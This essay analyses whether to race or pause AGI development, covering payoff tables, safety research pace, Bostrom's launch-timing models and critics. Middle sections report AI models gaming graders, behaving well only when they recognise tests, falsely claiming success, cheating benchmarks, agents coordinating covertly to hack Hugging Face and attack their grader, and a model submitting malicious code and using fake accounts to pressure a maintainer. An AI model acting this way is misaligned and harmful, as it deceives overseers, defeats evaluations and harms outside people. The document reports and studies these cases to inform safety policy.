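Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* argues that even a selfish country should not race, which the paper defines as acting mainly to reach AGI before others. It starts from the payoffs that a believer in racing might assign and changes them in three steps. The last column of the table shows when holding back is the better choice.

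| Payoffs | Both hold back | One races alone (racer, other) | Both race | When holding back is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they oppose | 3 each | 4, 0 | 2 each | Never |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 each | 4, 0 | 1 each | Never |
| Lasting control is doubtful | 3 each | 3, 0 | 1 each | Never, but equally good if the rival is certain to hold back |
| Cooperation brings gains | 5 each | 3, 0 | 1 each | If the rival's chance of holding back is above one in three |

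The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The last row is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by doing what the other does. The one-in-three threshold comes from comparing expected payoffs. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 5*q* for holding back and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) for racing, so holding back is better when *q* exceeds 1/3.

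To support the second row, they list five dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to develop. Racing also threatens nuclear deterrence, because a country that fears that AI could locate its submarines and missiles may put them on hair-trigger alert. Many safety tests also lose their value in a race, because finding that a system is dangerous does little good if nobody is prepared to stop building it.

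For the last row, they suggest that rivals could share safety research, prevent misuse together and verify one another's promises, as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on some things in the Cold War. This step matters more than the other two because without it, racing is never the worse choice in their tables, whatever the rival does. They warn against taking the exact numbers seriously, but their conclusion holds only if shared restraint is worth more than racing alone.

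They could have defended that ranking without appealing to the gains from cooperation. A country that races alone still hurries, so many of the same dangers should reduce its payoff too. If racing alone were worth 2 and shared restraint 3, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to hold back too.

### Replies to the case against racing

An advocate of racing can accept that the situation is a stag hunt and still race, because on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own numbers, racing is the better choice for someone who gives China a 10% chance of holding back. They answer that racing lowers that chance by convincing the rival that it must race too. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race whatever happens, but say that no such rival exists. They also wrote that no race to AGI was under way, citing low government investment, the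 movement of staff between countries and the free release of many leading models. That judgement now looks wrong about the United States, since the president has given the race as his reason for refusing a slowdown, but it may still be right about China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more troubling objection in 2024, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes. He called a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that military and economic supremacy was at stake, so they would be tempted to cheat on the treaty. This is persuasive if governments think AI will be powerful and controllable. The objection would weaken if accidents convinced governments on both sides that they could not control the systems they were building, because cheating offers much less if the winner loses control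 too.

The argument can also rest on ordinary advantage instead of lasting control. A country that falls a few years behind in AI could lose markets, skilled workers and battles even if no country dominates the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that this would matter but don't count it as a race, because it has no finish line and a country that falls behind can catch up later. Bauschard, who shares many of their doubts, still wants the United States to match China's drones and cyber defences. The risk of such losses is a good reason to keep up, but it doesn't require the leading country to go as fast as it can.

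Finally, a lead can improve safety. Amodei told ChinaTalk that he was still concerned about races and worried about the United States and China being evenly matched. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him, because the winner gives up less safety when its lead is larger and everyone knows it. But in that model the winner gives up only as much safety as it must, whereas a real company with a comfortable lead might use it to earn more money. A country can also widen its lead without speeding up its own frontier development, by slowing its rival through export controls or better protection against theft.

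## Whether extra time makes AI systems safer

Whether slower development makes AI systems safer depends on what people mean by time. Calendar time is the number of months before a more capable system arrives. Some work needs calendar time regardless of budget, such as watching how a model behaves over weeks of use, or passing a law. Research effort is the number of people, AI agents and chips working on safety, and a company can increase it without slowing anything else. Researchers also need access to systems capable enough to show the failures they want to prevent.

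A pause gives researchers more time but no stronger systems to study, while a bigger safety budget lets them do more work in the same time. Much of the disagreement about slowing down comes from different views of whether time, stronger systems or research effort is scarcest.

### How a system can meet a goal and defeat its purpose

Suppose a government tells an AI system to reduce deaths in a civil war, and judges it by the number of deaths in news reports. The system could lower that number by brokering a ceasefire, or by cutting the region's telephone and internet connections so that news of the killing never got out. The second might be quicker. Even if the government could count every death, the system could still succeed by imprisoning every man of fighting age, which would bring negative peace without justice.

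A system that learns the wrong goal but behaves well in every test is harder to detect than one that visibly misbehaves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two older examples. One program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game, but learned to run to the right instead. Another seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, but had learned to recognise which hospital took them. Both did well until their setting changed.

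### Models that learn what the grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a program called the grader scores a model's attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, watching the model won't show which it has learned.

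Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model follows what it believes its grader rewards or what it believes its developer prefers. They took snapshots from early and late in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between keeping a promise and finishing the work.

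| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot was honest when it predicted that honesty would score well, but seldom when it didn't. In 14 other coding tests, the snapshots also sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the trend varied between tests. OpenAI's released version of o3 had safety training, so these percentages do not apply to it. But Højmark and colleagues suspect that ordinary safety training may only make such a model better at guessing what its graders want.

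The experiment gives some support to each side. If models can pass tests by guessing what the testers want, companies that hurry will trust results they shouldn't. An extra year would not help much unless researchers spent it on better methods. But the early snapshot showed the problem only faintly, so researchers who had only weaker models to study might have missed it.

### Two incidents in July 2026

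InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a Redwood Research contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. About 700 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Amodei adds that they tried to break into the grader evaluating them, and that some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. The agents did little economic damage.

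In the same month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario and reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance did not explain its behavior.

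Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also more often described the situation as a test. They may be better behaved, or just better at recognising a test. By the time the report appeared, about three months after the incident, Anthropic had already built the newer models. That delay is a fair argument for a slower pace, since investigators need time to find out what went wrong before developers train the next system. But extra months help only if companies act on what they learn, and OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed internal warnings before their own incident.

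### Why Amodei changed his mind about waiting

In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and could not deceive, manipulate or hack to any significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two would help now because today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

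His argument about 2023 is right about access to capable systems, but it overlooks what else could have been done with the time. Governments could have used those six months to write rules and train inspectors, with or without a deceptive model to study. The weakness in his argument for waiting now is that someone in 2028 could say that the models of 2026 were the bacteria, and that the serious work could only now begin. The best reply is that researchers have hardly started on the failures they can already study. If they still have plenty to learn from today's models, a stronger model increases the danger sooner than it improves their understanding.

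Interpretability research, which tries to see inside models, shows what a year or two could realistically achieve. Amodei once hoped for something like a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal how a model works. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team explained that it had moved away from that aim because a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The team now favours work that can help safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

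Translating a model's internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. A simpler method is to read the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, but this is getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings suggest that each new generation makes one method of oversight worse while its replacement is still unfinished, so holding capability steady for a while would let the replacement catch up. They do not suggest that two years would produce the full scan.

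### Whether AI can do the safety research

If AI agents can do safety research, a company could do in a month the work that once took a year. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents can do such research on ten failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and complying with harmful requests. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduced each failure in a small model. The best methods worked on all ten failures, as well as on a test the agents had never seen and on larger models.

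For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had made proposals, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the people could not revise theirs. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the people. Agents were caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by building training data to imitate the benchmark, and those results were excluded.

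Benchmarks made this work easy to check, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important judgments in alignment have no such check. These include whether good behaviour in tests implies good behaviour in the world, and whether many imperfect results together show that a system is safe. AI agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people fail to notice. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but wrongly judging a powerful system safe could be fatal before anyone corrects the error.

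Combining results is particularly risky when one kind of AI produces them all. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three pass it is 0.1%. If they share the same blind spot, the chance is still 10%, and a company that treated the tests as independent would underestimate it by a factor of 100. Agents built from the same model probably share blind spots. They are also not yet very honest about their work. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts.

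AI can supply a lot of effort, but people still need time to check the results that benchmarks can't. Carlsmith, who considers automated alignment research very important, argues that even if AI systems do nearly all the work, it still matters how long they have to do it.

### Whether progress is outrunning oversight

Hurrying shortens tests, and short tests miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks, 100,000 test runs have about a 10% chance of revealing it. After release, if the model handles ten million tasks a day, it would do it about ten times a day. A company could use more chips to run more tests, but it can't speed up behaviour that takes days to develop, like the coordination among OpenAI's agents.

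Recursive self-improvement would make this worse. If investigating a model takes three months and a new model arrives every six, the findings come in time to improve the next one. If AI systems doing the research produce a new model every month, the findings describe a model three generations old. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that because so much about alignment is still uncertain, developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

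New data from OpenAI show that progress in pretraining has sped up. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts unseen text. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the losses of 13 models on the company's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

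AI's help with research may explain part of this, but gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more mundane explanation. According to *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once, with chips to spare. gw does not claim to know that this happened. It fits the loss data fairly well, since Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though it also warns that the test set is small.

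Broader measures of capability raise a similar doubt. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, sees little reason to credit AI coding agents with Anthropic's speedup, since they were too weak to explain OpenAI's. Large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both, as a one-time gain for each company. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks by contrast that AI labour has already made research about twice as fast. He still considers runaway acceleration far from inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it later.

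Recursive self-improvement is a real risk, but it is hard to predict when it might begin. If AI progress became self-reinforcing, oversight would fall further behind each month, whereas it can catch up after a one-off jump in capabilities.

### What builds up during a pause

Opponents of a pause reply that progress would jump once the pause ended, because chips and ideas would accumulate in the meantime. gw's account of OpenAI, if correct, describes a small example of this.

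Gan's economic model of an AI company can be used to estimate the jump. The company needs 18 months at full speed to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top experts at everything. Its computing power doubles every six months and its research capacity every twelve. If it pauses for a year at the start but keeps adding chips, it resumes with twice the research capacity and reaches the same end point in about 11 months. The pause therefore delays the end point by only about five months. Safety researchers get about 23 months instead of 18, but they have only the weakest system to study for the first 12, and they get less time with each of the more dangerous systems than they would without the pause.

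A company that catches up quickly after a pause spends less time at each dangerous level, which lowers risk. In Gan's example, this benefit outweighs the danger of the pause itself if the pause starts within the first 12.8 months, while a later pause adds risk. But if advances are more dangerous when they come faster, even an early pause could add risk.

Carlsmith points out that governments can monitor large stocks of chips much more easily than research on algorithms, and that each improvement in algorithms makes any chips outside their control more useful. Limits on one kind of training can also push companies towards another. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A cap on pretraining alone would therefore encourage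 more of the reinforcement learning that made o3 more likely to seek its grader's approval.

The accumulation argument is strongest against a pause that has a fixed end date, lets companies keep buying chips and leaves safety research unchanged. It is weaker if companies use the chips for safety work, since knowledge accumulates too. Pachocki proposes that companies wait at each limit until they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, which would at least prevent them from resuming without having learned anything.

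### How much safety work could do without a delay

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also by Gan, examines whether a company could become safer by putting more effort into safety research instead of delaying. The company divides its computing power among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). Half of what safety researchers normally learn requires only time, such as what they learn by studying models already in use. The other half requires computing power and has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. At full speed, the chance that people lose control of AI during the 18 months is 75%, a judgment Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

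A regulator then moves computing power to safety while limiting how much service customers lose. The smaller loss in the table is about two months' worth of normal service.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | none |
| Smaller sacrifice by customers, spread evenly | 58% | none |
| Smaller sacrifice by customers, mostly early | 51% | none |
| The same, but capability research may also slow | 50 to 51% | up to two weeks |
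| Sacrifice six times as large, by customers only | 30% | none |
| The same, but capability research may also slow | 15 to 21% | three to five months |

Starting early helps because knowledge gained at the beginning reduces all later danger. The best plan for the smaller sacrifice gives safety more than a third of the computing power at first and returns that share to 5% halfway through the gain in capability. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, this plan lowers it to 14%.

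In this model, more effort without any delay achieves most of the risk reduction possible for a modest sacrifice. Slowing down matters much more when society wants the risk very low. Customers should not always make the whole sacrifice. If the chips that capability research no longer needs at the end of the period could not serve customers, customers would gain less from an early finish, and research should give up some of its share too.

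All these figures depend on how much safety researchers learn in a month. Gan chose the rate to match another judgment from the AI Futures Project, that a year's pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. At that rate, each month of safety work at the usual 5% share removes about 8% of the remaining danger. If researchers learned only a tenth as fast, the same pause would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 71% at best. Bostrom's calculations of how long to wait also depend on assumed rates of safety progress.

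Companies could put much more effort into safety before they had to settle that question. According to a figure Gan cites, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of 2026.

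## Calculating how long it is worth waiting

Anyone willing to guess how quickly safety work lowers the risk can calculate how long to wait before launching superintelligence. Published answers range from no time to millions of years, and much of that range comes from disagreement about whose lives count.

### Why the impersonal view puts safety first

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what is lost when advanced technology arrives late. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. About that many lives are lost for every century that settling it is delayed, or more than ten trillion a second. If minds running on computers count as people, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

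Bostrom concludes that safety should take priority whenever it conflicts with speed, even though his argument seems to favor the greatest possible hurry. People today could speed up or delay the settling of space by decades at most, while galaxies last for billions of years. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of the total, which is the same expected loss as one extra percentage point of risk that humanity never settles space. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of about ten million years.

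The argument assumes that lives in the far future matter as much as lives today, that creating happy people is good in itself, and that the future would be worth having. Bostrom noted in the same paper that someone who counts only existing people would reach a different answer. Existing people benefit only if the technology arrives while they are alive, so the calculation has to weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. He made that comparison 23 years later, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

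### Where the 97% comes from

The simplest model in the 2026 paper compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that aligned superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

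(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high because the assumed gain in years of life is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The 97% figure is the level of risk at which launching now and never launching give people now alive the same life expectancy. Bostrom does not say that humanity should accept that risk. When readers on LessWrong objected to the person-affecting view, he replied that he would not argue that it was correct or "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and says that the models alone do not support any particular policy.

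### The best time to launch

Waiting is usually better than either of those options. Bostrom's timing model uses four quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, which gives people an average of 40 more years.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
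- *r* is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, *r* = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105.

After *t* years the risk has fallen to *p*₀e^(−*rt*), but only a share e^(−*m*₀*t*) of today's people are still alive to benefit. Their life expectancy is highest if the launch comes at

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once.

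With an initial risk of 20%, the expression is 0.2 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of 0.67 years, or about eight months. With an initial risk of 50%, the expression is 2.68 and the wait is 9.4 years.

In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of safety work would remove about a tenth of the remaining risk, or two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and a launch would have saved 81% of them, or about 2% of the population. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only while the risk is above this level. The initial risk affects only how long the risk takes to fall that far. The exact threshold is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), or 18.6%.

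The rate of safety progress has a large and rather odd effect:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

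The longest waits are justified when safety research works at a moderate pace. If it hardly works, waiting does little to reduce the risk, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough. In the model, someone who puts the risk at 50% should launch immediately if safety research is nearly useless, but wait nine years if it is moderately good. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research works, so the model can't be used to choose between the two.

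Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% is also questionable because, although it gives the right average lifespan, it puts far too many of the deaths in the next few years. By his own count of daily deaths, the actual rate is 0.76% a year, less than a third as high. With 0.76% in the formula, the risk at launch falls from 19% to 6%. The wait grows from eight months to 11 years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to 20 if it is 50%. These waits are somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but for delays of a decade or so the actual death rate is a much better guide. So the simple model understates how long even people who care only about those now alive should wait.

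### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications. The table shows the waits when risk falls by 10% a year. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after success is twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
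| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years makes a longer wait worthwhile because it reduces the gain from success. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18, so success would less than double the value of what they have.

The better life would be after a successful launch, the shorter the wait that is worthwhile, because people spend each year of delay without the improvement. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also shortens the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. But with a 3% discount rate, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 34%, however good life would be afterward, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

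Bostrom sets the level of risk aversion using health economists' estimates of how people value longer lives. In his main version, doubling the length of a life raises its value by only 67%. Someone with these preferences would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death in exchange for twice as much life. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip on those terms, and it seems unlikely that many more would accept 40%. The estimates come from choices about lifespans of ordinary length, so applying them to a life of 1,400 years is a guess. Someone who thinks a life is more or less complete at 70 would wait much longer. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that extra years seem worthless mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

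### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's fuller model separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between its arrival and its full deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" when AGI arrives, because researchers can then study the real system and get its help. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that, it falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the following year, 5% a year for the next five years and 2% a year from then on.

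The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. If society could also choose when AGI arrives, it would do best in both cases to skip the five years of research beforehand, build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. That pause would remove 48% of the risk, while the five years of research would have removed only 23%. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that society should move quickly to AGI, then be prepared to slow down before deploying it fully.

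He also lets developers test the system during the pause. A test fails with a probability equal to the system's true risk. Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to carry a 20% risk or an 80% risk. The safer system is four times as likely to pass, so after one pass the developer should be 80% confident that it has the safer one, and its estimate of the risk drops from 50% to 32%. A failure would raise the estimate to 68%, which is a reason to keep working. The best plan then depends on the test results instead of setting a fixed launch date. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by two years, at slightly higher risk.

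The advice to hurry to AGI depends heavily on the size of the windfall, and the rates Bostrom uses for it are illustrative. If Amodei is right that 2026 models already offer an almost endless supply of insight, some of the windfall is available now, and there is less reason to rush towards stronger systems to get it.

Pausing between finishing a system and deploying it may not be safe either. Bostrom's models place all the risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, so a finished system that nobody has deployed does no harm in them. But in July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked outside companies. A pause at this stage would also come just when rivals were closest to finishing their own systems. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer could pause alone only while its lead lasted, which he puts at a few months.

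The tests rely on a dangerous system failing more often than a safe one. The late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiment is a reason to doubt that this holds. A system that behaved well whenever it recognised a test would pass no matter how dangerous it was, so its developer would learn nothing from the result.

Better medicine would mean fewer deaths during a pause. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 if new treatments cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI existed, without anyone deploying it. Bostrom says progress in longevity medicine, or in freezing bodies for later revival, would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline for people now alive. One LessWrong reader complained that he never estimates how likely such progress is over the next 20 to 40 years, although it is the main alternative to superintelligence for saving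 those people. The complaint is fair, because narrow AI that slowed ageing would save lives and remove much of the reason to accept the risks of superintelligence.

### Objections to the person-affecting model

Häggström describes Bostrom's statement that he is adopting the person-affecting view as "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that he only worked out what one view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for what he publishes now and what he postpones, especially if the postponed analysis might come too late. The thought of policymakers reading the paper gives Häggström nightmares.

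When LessWrong readers made similar complaints, Bostrom replied that if ethics is complicated, it helps to isolate one element and analyse it, and that he had already done this for the impersonal view in earlier papers. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but a weaker one of how he presents it. In the abstract he says flatly that developing superintelligence "is not like playing Russian roulette", and in the conclusion he calls surgery the appropriate analogy. Both statements hold only if future generations don't count, and a reader could easily miss that condition.

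Häggström also objects that the models measure people's wellbeing and mostly leave out what they want. He expects that an average person would not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom agrees that the models leave out some of people's wishes. He thinks their wishes for their families roughly cancel out, because love for grandchildren is a reason to want a later launch and love for grandparents is a reason to want an earlier one. But no opposing wish offsets the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom left for an analysis he has not yet written.

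The main dispute on LessWrong was over how strong that wish is. Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on people now alive than on nuclear waste or climate change, and may even harm future generations on balance by leaving them debts. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critic said practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily to the end, yet little would be wrong with it under a model that counts only the wellbeing of existing people. Another reader cited a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked without further explanation, did not find extinction uniquely bad. The critic's argument is stronger, because people can want to avoid extinction for more than their own sake without thinking it uniquely bad.

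The same critic asked what Bostrom's reasoning would have recommended to earlier generations. Suppose a medieval kingdom could have taken a gamble with a small chance of making its people immortal and a large chance of ending the human race. The gamble could have increased their life expectancy, but nobody alive today would be grateful to them for taking it. On the person-affecting view this is no objection, because in the Middle Ages we were only possible people. Most other people will see it as a reason to doubt the view.

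Two further objections concern the outcomes being compared. Bostrom's models include ordinary life, a very long good life and death, but leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Including these would lower the acceptable risk. The models also add up life-years regardless of who gets them. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that a launch that killed 97% of people and gave the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, since 3% of 1,400 is 42 years, two more than the average person has left now.

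### What changes when future generations count

Even a little concern for future generations greatly increases how long it is worth waiting. One LessWrong reader supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In Bostrom's basic model, with an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, that sacrifice extends the wait from eight months to about 11 years and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Near the date that maximizes the life expectancy of people now alive, waiting a few more years hardly reduces it but removes a large part of the risk to everyone after them.

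In 2021, Damon Binder published a simpler model for decision-makers who care only about humanity's survival. Humanity faces a constant yearly risk *m* of extinction from other causes and can launch superintelligence whenever it likes. If the system is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential, and if not, it goes extinct. Binder's rule for making the good outcome as likely as possible is to wait while the chance of success is growing by a yearly percentage greater than *m*. If the transition risk, meaning the chance that the launch causes extinction, falls at a proportional rate *r* per year, humanity should launch when that risk reaches *m*/(*m* + *r*).

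The table compares this rule with the others, again for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

| What counts | Yearly risk while waiting | Risk at launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, with today's actual death rate | 0.76% | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| The same as Bostrom, with a tenth of life expectancy given up for later generations | 2.5% | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
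| Humanity's survival (Binder) | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

Waiting does much less harm in the last row because humanity does not age. Old people die during a 29-year wait, but humanity has only about a 3% risk of extinction from other causes in that time.

Binder's rule allows a launch before AI is perfectly safe. Under the rule, if safety progress slowed to 2% a year, humanity should launch at a risk of about 5%, because after that each year of waiting would add more background risk than it took off the risk of launching. If the background risk never fell, even a very dangerous launch would eventually be better than never launching. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

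In the model, the acceptable level of risk also depends on who decides. A government that feared nuclear war and put its own yearly risk of destruction at 1% would launch at a risk of about 9%. A new safety technique might therefore lead it to launch when the risk was low enough for the government but still far too high for humanity.

### Barnett's case against longtermist delay

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, rejects using *Astronomical Waste* to justify slowing AI. His main argument is that an asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and might settle the galaxy themselves. In that case, he argues, eight billion people would die, which he considers terrible, but 10²³ future lives would not be lost. He suspects that people who disagree value the human species for its own sake, which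 impartial utilitarianism gives them no reason to do.

Without the astronomical numbers, the choice depends on comparing the lives lost to AI with the lives lost to delay. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. Both judgments fit the medical calculation, in which a year's delay must lower the risk by about 0.76 points to be worthwhile. He adds that any AI able to exterminate humanity could also cure human diseases, so people who fear AI's power should expect great benefits from it as well.

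Whether the argument succeeds depends on what the AI systems would do with the galaxy. If they felt nothing, or cared only about some goal they had acquired by accident in training, the loss could be almost as great as if the galaxy were empty. Barnett replies that computers may well be conscious, and that without evidence either way, an AI civilisation could as easily be better than ours as worse.

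That reply assumes that, because we don't know whether the successors would do better or worse than humanity, the two possibilities cancel out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the successors' future would be worthless and a 90% chance that it would be as good as ours. One percentage point of takeover risk would then equal a tenth of a point of existential risk, which by Bostrom's reckoning would still be worth about a million years' delay. To offset this, Barnett needs a matching chance that the successors would do better than humanity. That is possible, but it seems unlikely of a system that has just killed eight billion people. He is right that advocates of delay often assume the successors would do worse and seldom argue for it.

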